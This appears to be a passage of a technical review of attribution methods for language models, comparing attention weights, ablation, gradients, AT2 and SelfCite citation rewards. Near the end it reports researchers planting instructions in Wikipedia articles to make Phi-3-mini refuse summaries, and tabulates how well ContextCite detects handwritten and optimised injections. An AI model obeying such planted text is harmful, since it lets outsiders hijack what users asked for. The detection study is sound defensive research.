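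They swapped only the states at the question, which came after the suggestion, and at filler tokens such as line breaks, indents and punctuation. This closed 16 per cent of the gap between the two runs' predictions for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Swapping the same number of random positions did much less. So part of the suggestion's influence passed through tokens unrelated to its content, and an attention score would have attributed that part to a line break or to the question. Most of the gap remained, so the suggestion also influenced the predictions by other routes.

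Attention rollout tries to follow information from layer to layer. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix, and multiplies the layers' matrices together. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's state to the next layer. Suppose "joined" attends to "1950" with a weight of 0.4 in the first layer, and the position that produces "35" attends to "joined" with a weight of 0.5 in the second. Averaging with the identity matrix halves these weights, so the path from "1950" through "joined" to "35" adds 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, to the influence of "1950". Rollout accounts for such indirect paths, but it treats every value vector as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it less effective than plain averaging.

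Even perfect tracking of this kind would describe only the run that took place, not what the model would have done without the fact. In the prompt that gave the birth year twice, an attention head might put nearly all its weight on one of the two sentences, yet deleting that sentence would hardly change the step.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before large language models became common. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention on eight classification and two question-answering datasets. The main models were LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text word by word) with one layer of attention on top.

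"Attention is not Explanation" makes two arguments. First, attention weights often failed to correlate with gradients and leave-one-out scores, although those two measures of importance agreed well with each other. Second, it was easy to find very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction, both by shuffling a trained model's attention weights and by searching for the most different set that kept the prediction within a small tolerance. The paper argues that if several sets of weights produce the same output, no one set can be the explanation of it.

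Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but disputed the one based on substituted attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so substituting arbitrary weights breaks that connection. The search for alternative weights also had too much freedom, because it could adjust each token's weight separately for every review. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, while the output is a single number. They also argued that attention need only provide *an* explanation, so the existence of another doesn't make the original wrong.

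In their own experiments, they found that classifiers did almost as well on two news datasets with all attention weights forced to be equal as with learned weights (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Attention contributed little to performance on these datasets, so changing the weights there could not show whether attention explains the predictions. They then trained a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours and gave it preset weights from different sources. The table shows its F1 scores on two sets of medical records and two sets of film reviews.

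| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned by itself. It did much worse with the deliberately different weights on three of the four datasets, even though the model they came from made similar predictions. An LSTM's attention evidently contains information about which words matter for the task.

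However, Wiegreffe and Pinter did not refute the argument that matters for attribution. The simple network shows that attention weights pick out useful words, but an analyst who wants to know what a particular output depended on needs the weights to agree with leave-one-out scores, and they often didn't in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

Serrano and Smith reached a similar result in the same year by removing words until a classifier changed its decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises their finding that rankings combining each weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weights alone.

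### What has been found in large language models

*ContextCite* extended the comparison to context facts. On Llama-3-8B, averaged attention performed almost as well as ContextCite's own scores. On Phi-3-mini, with the same datasets and tests, it did badly, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that attention is not consistently reliable for this purpose. An analyst would have needed ablations to discover this difference between the models, because it was not visible in the attention weights themselves.

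Dangal and Shakya changed attention weights to test whether the model's behaviour would also change. They used small models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and focused on function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Earlier experiments had suggested that these tokens help a model keep track of context. For example, inserting commas at natural clause boundaries made later words easier to predict. They therefore added a constant to the raw attention score of every function token before the softmax, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent.

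Predictions did not improve on GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed early signs of harm, and on OPT-1.3B gains at some distances cancelled losses at others. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention weight they receive.

This is suggestive, but the experiment was mild. On two of the models, the average weight on a function token rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014. The researchers confirmed the increase for tokens five places back, but not at the longer distances where they report no effect, and they used only two random seeds for each of the two LLaMA models. An experiment can also move attention in an unhelpful direction without showing that attention is unimportant.

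### Learning which heads to use

Some attention heads are more informative than others, but averaging treats them all as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a report on an American football game. When asked for the kicker's shortest field goal, Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and then listed all three distances. One head in layer 19 had put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 had put high weights on unrelated parts of the text.

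The AT2 method assigns each attention head a coefficient that reflects how useful its weights are for predicting ablation scores. The next table illustrates this with two invented heads.

| Fact | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | Average | 10 × head 1 + 0 × head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (born in 1950) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| B (joined in 1985) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| C (institute in Oslo) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.1 |

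Oslo ranks first by the average. With a coefficient of 10 for head 1 and 0 for head 2, the ranking matches the order of the leave-one-out scores from the earlier example (3.00, 2.30 and 0.03).

To learn the coefficients for a model, AT2 works through a set of training examples:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and the model's responses to them, and treat each sentence of a response as a step.
2. For each example, block a random half of the source tokens from the model's attention and record the logit of the step's probability. Do this 32 times with different random halves.
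3. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain. A token's score is the sum, over all heads, of its weight times the head's coefficient.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded logits.

The coefficients all start equal, so before training AT2 is the same as average attention. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, after which scoring a new step needs no ablations. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for each step, so it uses as many passes in about 2,000 steps as AT2 uses in training.

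Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested the method on four context datasets with 400 examples each, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which fits a new surrogate to every example using many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did badly. Results were also comparable when they traced the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to both its prompt and its chain of thought.

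The coefficients carry over well to new material. AT2 did about as well after training on a general collection of instructions as after training on the target task, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. But the coefficients don't seem to carry over between models in any simple way, since the large ones cluster in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and are spread more evenly in the other two models.

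Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used AT2 to cut down the passages in HotpotQA before the model answered again. This improved answers more than using average attention or surrogates fitted to 32 ablations. AT2 had the advantage of training on other HotpotQA questions, whereas the surrogates were fitted from scratch for each question.

So attention weights contain the information, at least as far as ablations can measure it, but learning how to extract it requires ablations. The tests of AT2 also use ablations, so they are circular in the same way as all such tests.

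AT2 scores also have no fixed scale. AT2 is trained on a correlation computed separately within each training example, and multiplying all the predictions by ten doesn't change that correlation. The scores rank the facts for one step, but a score of 3.0 doesn't mean that the step becomes 20 times less probable without the fact, and there is no equivalent of the factor-of-two cut-off. If the model wrote the step from memory, the true effects may all be close to zero, and AT2 could still produce a ranking that looks normal.

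*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to models that reason about images. It uses the attention weight from each head as a separate feature, 1,152 in total for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, to predict the effect of blocking a region of the image. The features come only from examples the model answered correctly. That may suit a display for users, but someone tracing a mistake would need evidence that the estimates also hold for wrong answers.

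### What distance does to attention

Attention weights tend to be lower for text further back, which matters for long prompts and long chains of reasoning. Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, measured this on 60 competition maths problems. They used a large model to pick out five to seven key insights in each chain of reasoning, then inserted blank filler between an insight and the answer, increasing the distance by up to 40 per cent without changing the insight.

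Lei and colleagues looked at the raw scores from before the softmax, because the weights would have fallen anyway as more tokens shared a total of 1. If 1,000 tokens have equal raw scores, each gets a weight of 0.001. Adding 400 more with the same score lowers each weight to about 0.0007. The average raw score from the answer to the insights fell by 19.2 per cent on Qwen3-8B and by 3.3 per cent on Gemma-4-31B-it, measured in each model's last layer that attends to the full text.

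The fall was statistically clear in both models, but the percentages are hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the weights unchanged. A fall from 5 to 4 has the same effect on the weights as a fall from 105 to 104, but the first is a 20 per cent fall and the second is about 1 per cent. The percentages therefore don't show that Qwen3-8B lost more attention than Gemma-4-31B-it.

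Lei and colleagues think that when a fact's attention weight falls, its influence falls too. They had models repeat their insights closer to the text being generated, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.65 points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. This fits their account, although writing a summary could also help for other reasons.

Dangal and Shakya tested much shorter distances and found evidence against a simple link between a model's attention and its ability to recall a fact. In three small models, the average weight on a token 50 places back was 79 to 90 per cent lower than on one 5 places back. They placed a fact containing an invented name among three similar facts and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. More capable models did better on this test, but how quickly a model's attention fell with distance did not predict how well it did.

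Attribution by average attention therefore tends to give higher scores to recent text, including what the model has just written. Recent text sometimes deserves the higher score, since a model often does rely on its last few sentences. Ablation can test each case. If deleting a distant fact lowers the step's log-probability by 3, that fact should count as an influence despite its low attention weight.

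### Gradients as another shortcut

Gradients are the other common substitute for ablation. The gradient of the step's log-probability with respect to a token measures how fast the log-probability would change if the token's vector changed slightly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summed the absolute values of these gradients for each sentence, so every score is positive, like an attention weight. Multiplying the gradients by the token's vector would keep the sign, but it worked less well.

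One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens. It takes more time and memory than a forward pass, and AT2 runs more than eight times as fast. AT2 also beat the gradient scores consistently in the tests by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry.

A gradient can mislead because it describes a small change, and deletion is a large one. If we faded out fact A gradually, the step's log-probability might fall by only 0.05 in the first half of the fade, while the model can still read the year, and by 2.95 in the second half. Extrapolating from the slope at the start would give a total effect of about 0.1, but the true effect is 3.00.

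Integrated gradients, a refined version, averages the slopes along the whole path. When only one fact is faded out, this gives exactly 3.00. In practice, the method usually fades everything out together and divides the total effect among the parts, so a part's score may not equal the effect of removing only that part.

Im and colleagues compared integrated gradients with ablation in October 2026, ablating edits to the model's internal state rather than facts in the prompt. They trained a small network to make these edits at each token, so that a run with the suggestion about the author would behave like a run without it, and vice versa. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each edit contributed. To check a score, they switched off that edit and measured how much further the predictions moved from the target.

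For each response they checked ten edits, the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size gave 0.36 and 0.53. Integrated gradients were clearly better than size, but the choice of edits probably inflated their correlations, since telling top-scoring edits from random ones is easier than ordering edits of similar importance. The result is encouraging for this kind of internal edit, but it doesn't establish that integrated gradients predict the effect of deleting a sentence.

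### Reading attention and blocking it

Blocking attention is a form of ablation because it changes the model's run, whereas reading attention weights leaves the run unchanged. The masking experiments in *Thought Anchors* are therefore ablations. AT2 uses both methods, first blocking tokens to learn its coefficients and afterwards only reading attention weights.

The "Oslo" example shows how much the results can differ. The value vector for "Oslo" is close to zero, so the token contributes almost nothing to the head's output. If the analyst blocks it, however, the softmax divides its weight of 0.70 between the remaining tokens, raising "1950" from 0.20 to 0.67 and "1985" from 0.10 to 0.33. The output becomes (2.33, 0.67), which has the same direction as before but is more than three times as long. The weight on "Oslo" therefore affected the output by limiting how much the two years contributed.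 Whether that matters to the step depends on the rest of the model, so the analyst has to complete the run and check the step's probability to find out.

### When to use which

The original run already computes the attention weights, so an analyst can use them to score every sentence of a long answer without generating more text. The prompt also stays intact, which avoids the broken references and gaps that deletion can leave. Attention weights can also provide a hint when ablation scores are uninformative. If two sentences give the birth year, deleting either one has almost no effect, but if nearly all the attention weight from "35" falls on one of them, the model may well have taken the year from there.

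Attention weights can be hard to get. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (2024) gives high memory use and a lack of support from popular inference software and proprietary models as reasons why few researchers had used them with large models. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a model with 1,152 heads computes about 58 billion weights, which would fill 115 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention software avoids storing the weights, but an analyst can recompute the ones they need afterwards. These are only the weights from the step's tokens, which take up less than one gigabyte for a step of 40 tokens. Analysts can't get the weights from a proprietary model that returns only text.

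For a single step that matters, such as a wrong figure in a medical summary, ablation is the sensible choice because it takes only a few dozen forward passes and measures the effect instead of predicting it. Repeating those passes for every sentence is too much computation for a service that has to show sources for everything it produces. AT2 suits such a service better, provided that someone has trained the coefficients for that exact model and compared the scores with real ablations on a sample of the service's own prompts. Plain averages of attention weights over heads are good enough for a quick look, but they need the same kind of check before they are used for anything more.

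Attention weights and ablation also work well in sequence, with attention used to choose candidates and ablation to test them. *ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this to find superfluous steps in chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer. It ranks the steps by the average attention they receive from the answer, removes the lowest-ranked ones, and makes the model answer immediately from what is left. If the answer is still right, it removes more steps, and if not, it removes fewer. A poor ranking makes this search less efficient, but removing a necessary step would still show up as a wrong answer.

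When the context is very long, an analyst can use attention to choose which facts to ablate. If attention narrows a thousand sentences to a shortlist of twenty, leave-one-out scoring of those twenty takes 21 forward passes. The shortlist may omit something important, so the analyst runs two more passes. One keeps only the shortlist in the prompt, to test whether it is sufficient, and the other removes only the shortlist, to test whether it is necessary. If the step stays probable without the shortlist, either the remaining sentences repeat the same information or the step does not depend on the context.

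## What a high or low score says about the model's use of a fact

A removal score measures how much less probable a step becomes when a fact is missing. Most people who compute one want to know whether the model used the fact and whether it used it properly. The score alone isn't enough to determine this, because very different situations can produce the same score.

### Four causes of a low score

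A fact can score close to zero for any of these reasons:

- It has nothing to do with the step, like the mention of Oslo in the step about Dr Lind's age.
- Another sentence in the prompt gives the same information.
- The model has already written the fact, or something that follows from it, earlier in its answer.
- The model learned the fact in training and can write the step without reading it.

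In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B read the Wikipedia article on Sir Robert Askin and answered that he represented the Liberal Party of Australia. No sentence in the article had a ContextCite score above 0.04. For part of a news summary by the same model, the top score was 34.3. The article probably mentions Askin's party many times, and the model may also have learned it in training. Either or both could explain the low scores.

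### When the model already knows the fact

Suppose a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital. The model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.97. Without the sentence, the probability is still 0.96, because the model learned the answer in training (in-weight knowledge). The sentence's leave-one-out score is therefore log(0.97 / 0.96), or about 0.01, even though the sentence states the answer.

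The score of 0.01 is a correct answer to the counterfactual question, because the model would have been almost exactly as likely to write "Paris" without the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this the right result for a method that looks for causes, but they warn that users may find it unintuitive.

Trinh and colleagues warn that a system that uses the scores to decide which passages to keep could throw away evidence that a reader needs to check the answer. Their example is a sentence in software documentation about a command that works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. A programmer needs that sentence because the answer depends on the version, but it scores low if the model already learned this fact in training.

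This is a good objection to using removal scores to choose evidence for readers, but it doesn't make the scores wrong. A reader who wants support for the answer "Paris" needs corroborative attribution, which finds the supporting sentence whether or not the model could answer without it.

A low score doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, either. The model may have read "Paris" in the prompt and used its memory only when the sentence was missing, which is another case of preemption. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that this is common. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while writing) as input, to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Their training examples were Wikipedia passages that allowed only one source, because each passage either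 lacked a name that the model could recall or contained one that it couldn't. On new passages of this kind, the best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96.

The researchers then applied a simpler probe, with an F1 score of about 0.92, to questions that models could answer from either the context or their training. It classified 87.1 per cent of the answers as coming from the context. If those classifications are right, models usually take an answer from the context even when they could produce it without the context, and a removal test would not detect this.

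Nobody knows the true source of those answers, though. The probe's success rate fell to 0.724 when a passage about something else happened to contain the words of an answer the model could give without it. So some of the 87.1 per cent may reflect the presence of the answer's words in the prompt, whether or not the model used them.

### Teaching a model part of its context

In-weight knowledge is hard to study in public models because their developers rarely disclose the training data. Trinh and colleagues therefore added the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning the models on only one of two collections of documents. They used both collections and a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity to build WMDP-Cyber++, a dataset of 1,987 questions. For each question, they retrieved ten passages from each collection, had GPT-4o rate them for relevance, and kept the best three from each. GPT-4o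 then joined the six passages, in random order, into one continuous document with markers for where each began.

The models learned the material. Without any context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent.

The researchers used ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to rank the passages before and after fine-tuning. Unlike the other three, TokenShapley compares the hidden states of the answer's tokens with those of the context's tokens. The table shows how well the rankings from before and after fine-tuning agreed, on the scale that gives most weight to the top places.

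| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Identical rankings would score 1, while two random orders of six passages would score about 0.31 to 0.33. The ranking before fine-tuning therefore barely predicted the ranking afterwards with TracLLM, and with AttriBoT on the smaller models.

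After fine-tuning, scores also fell for the three methods that use the answer's log-probability, as one would expect if the models depended less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues count the low agreement as a failure of the methods, because they want the scores to reflect the knowledge in a passage. But scores that measure the effect of a passage's text should change, because the fine-tuned model depends less on some passages. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the new knowledge from other effects of fine-tuning. Training on unrelated documents might also change the order of passages with similar scores.

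### Telling the two sources apart

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores can show which passages a model has already learned. They reasoned that if a relevant passage hardly affects the answer, the model probably knows its content. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage "in-context" if it had at least a sixth of the total positive score and "in-weight" if it had less. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also considered how well the model could answer without context. The two groups are the same size, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, and other cut-offs didn't help.

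The result shows that these scores can't reliably identify the source of a model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the scores themselves are wrong, because the labels record which collection a passage came from, not what the model used. If a passage from the unseen collection is useless for the question, it should score low. The rule would then label it "in-weight", which would count as an error even though the low score was correct.

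The choice of questions adds to the difficulty, because the test includes only those that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context. The model may not need any of the six passages to answer them, so an accurate removal method could give all six low scores that don't distinguish one passage from another.

Fine-tuning also only approximates pretraining. Trinh and colleagues made three passes through the documents using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. A fact like the capital of France appears in a huge number of documents and phrasings during pretraining, so a model may recall it more reliably than a fact from documents it was trained on three times. They recommend repeating the experiment with other kinds of fine-tuning.

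### Probable answers and correct answers

The same study compares two ways of judging attribution methods. Likelihood-based measures, such as the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, test how well a method predicts changes in the probability of the original answer. Trinh and colleagues propose a task-based measure, which uses how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly with no context, 80 per cent with the full context, 74 per cent with only the top passages and 65 per cent without them. The full context adds 30 points. The top passages alone recover 24, so their sufficiency is 0.8, and removing them loses 15, so their necessity is 0.5. The measure is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

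The researchers compute it on the models before fine-tuning, to limit the influence of in-weight knowledge. These are some of the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score, TyDi QA | Task-based measure, top three passages, WMDP-Cyber++ |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.45 |

ContextCite comes first on one measure and last on the other. TracLLM had the best task-based result in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of passages, while ContextCite and AttriBoT usually led on the likelihood-based measures, which closely resemble what those two methods compute. However, the task-based results come from the cybersecurity questions and the likelihood-based ones from other datasets, so the data may explain part of the difference.

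### What a high score can mean

A high score shows that the step depended on the sentence, but it can do so in several ways. The model may have used the fact correctly, as when it subtracts 1950 from 1985. It may have misread the fact, as when it mistakes the year Dr Lind joined the institute for the year the institute opened. The sentence may be a planted instruction that the model followed. Or the sentence may have affected only the wording, as with the phrase "and raised" in the answer about Beyoncé's birthplace.

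A sentence can also trigger a response without supplying any of its content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted text in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. The model did refuse to summarise the article on Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the planted text, so ContextCite had correctly identified the cause.

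An analyst can often tell these cases apart by reading the high-scoring sentence next to the step and checking which tokens lost probability.

The score does not measure whether the step is true. If Dr Lind was really born in 1957, fact A still scores 3.00, but the age of 35 is wrong.

Heavy reliance on the context does not show that an answer is reliable. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. When a probe indicated that the model had relied on the passage anyway, the risk of error was up to 70 per cent higher. The opposite mistake, relying on memory when the answer was in the passage, raised the risk by about 30 per cent.

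### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Deleting fact A tests whether the model needed the sentence, while changing 1950 to 1960 tests how the model uses the year. If the model subtracts, it should write that Dr Lind was 25 when she joined. If it still writes 35, the age must come from somewhere else. The analyst should change every mention of the year and have the model write its answer again from the beginning, because its earlier text may still contain the old year.

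The test works for misread facts too. If the analyst changes 1985 to 1990 in fact B and the model now writes that the institute opened in 1990, then the false date came from fact B.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used such changes to check attribution scores. In one case, a question-answering model built on RoBERTa, an older language model, was asked whether two films were both documentaries. It correctly answered yes, and two attribution methods gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the films' descriptions. But the model still answered yes when the researchers changed "documentary" to "romance" in either description or both, even though a user would naturally conclude from the scores that it had compared the descriptions.

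They then tested how well scores predict such reactions. They took 50 yes-or-no questions, wrote three altered versions of each and recorded whether any of them changed the model's answer. LIME and SHAP, which, like ContextCite, fit a linear formula to random ablations, predicted this correctly for 72 per cent of the questions. Their own method, which applies gradients to attention weights, was right for 84 per cent. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 52 per cent.

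These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Ye and colleagues chose the cut-off for each method that worked best on the same questions they tested it on. The figures also come from scoring single words in an older kind of model. The documentary case is still a useful warning, because a high score on the expected word made the model look as if it had reasoned when it hadn't.

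A model may have used a fact even if its answer stays the same when that fact is changed. For example, if the prompt is changed to state that the capital of France is Lyon and the model still writes "Paris", the contradiction with what it learned in training may have caused it to disregard the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* makes this objection to earlier research, which inferred the source of an answer from such contradictions. The test is therefore most informative for facts that the model is unlikely to have learned.

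The table lists follow-up tests for the steps about Dr Lind's age and her eligibility for the fellowship.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the facts | The step stays about as probable | The model learned the answer in training, or its own earlier text supplies it |
| Remove fact A and its duplicate together | A large drop, although each scored low alone | Either sentence can supply the birth year |
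| Remove fact A and the model's earlier sentence about her age | A large drop in the probability of the conclusion about the fellowship | The birth year influenced the conclusion through the earlier sentence |
| Change 1950 to 1960 throughout and generate the answer again | The model writes 25 | It works out the age from the birth year |
| The same change | The model still writes 35 | It knows the age from training, or it trusts its memory over the prompt |

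Removing all the facts is a sensible first test because it takes one forward pass and shows whether the step depends on them at all.

### Checking answers, shortening prompts and finding planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three practical uses of the scores. The first was checking an answer against its top-scoring sentences, which worked better than checking it against the whole context. But if the model answered from knowledge stored in its weights, those sentences may have little to do with the answer, and a correct answer can look unsupported. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further but doesn't by itself show that the answer is wrong.

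Cohen-Wang and colleagues shortened the context to the documents containing the top 2 to 16 sentences in HotpotQA, or the top 8 to 128 in Natural Questions. This improved the answers, even though the same sentences had led to the old ones. The researchers explain that a model can fail by relying on the wrong sentences or by misreading the right ones among distractions. Removing the distractions helps only with misreading.

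The results for planted instructions depended on the model and the attack. The optimised attacks are strings of text that a search procedure found to be effective.

| Model and attack | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

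The overall success rate of more than 95 per cent comes mostly from the 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. There were too few attacks on Phi-3-mini for a precise estimate, partly because optimised attacks on that model worked in only about 2 per cent of 1,000 attempts.

### Rewarding good citations in training

Training a model to give correct answers doesn't necessarily make it cite the sources it used. Khan and Bhuyan compared an instruction-tuned model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents cited passages they hadn't used about as often as the original model did, and one did so slightly more often.

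Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citations themselves. Their model writes the numbers of the supporting sentences after each statement. The reward for a citation is

reward = log P(statement given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement given everything except the cited sentences)

This score is the sum of a necessity score and a sufficiency score. The necessity score is the drop in probability when the cited sentences are removed from the context. The sufficiency score compares the probability given only the cited sentences with the probability given the full context. The full-context term cancels out when the two scores are added.

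The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had already trained to cite. For each statement, the model generated ten possible citations, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They also fine-tuned the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. GPT-4o then judged on five datasets whether the cited sentences supported the statements.

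| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, best of ten citations | 79.1 |

The reward measures what caused a statement, while GPT-4o judged what supported it, so the improvement suggests that the two kinds of attribution often agree on these tasks. Both parts of the reward helped. On HotpotQA, choosing the best of ten candidates raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6 using necessity alone, to 67.0 using sufficiency alone, and to 68.8 using their sum.

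The reward also favoured citations that were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to cite too much. Its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the favoured ones. With this change, F1 reached 71.5.

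In-weight knowledge could also distort the reward by shrinking the gap between right and wrong citations. In the three-fact example, the step about Dr Lind's age has a probability of 0.58 with only facts A and B and 0.02 with only fact C. Citing A and B earns log(0.58 / 0.02), or 3.37, and citing C earns −3.37. In a prompt with two sentences, one stating that Paris is the capital of France and the other describing the Louvre, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.97 with only the first sentence and 0.96 with only the second. The right citation would then earn 0.01 and the wrong one −0.01. A minor side effect of shortening the prompt could determine which citation scores higher, and the model would learn arbitrary preferences about what to cite for the facts it knows best.

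With longer statements, a model may take its exact phrasing from the context even when it knows the fact. The reward would then be higher for the sentence whose wording the model copied than for a sentence that gives better evidence.

Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite's reward as a case where treating removal scores as direct evidence could mislead. Chuang and colleagues don't list knowledge stored in the model's weights among their method's limitations. The higher F1 shows that any distortion didn't outweigh the benefits on the test questions. The harm is also limited because the model itself generates the candidates, and many of them will be reasonable citations whichever one scores highest. A developer could reduce the risk further by measuring each statement's probability without any documents and excluding from the training data those the model can already produce from memory.
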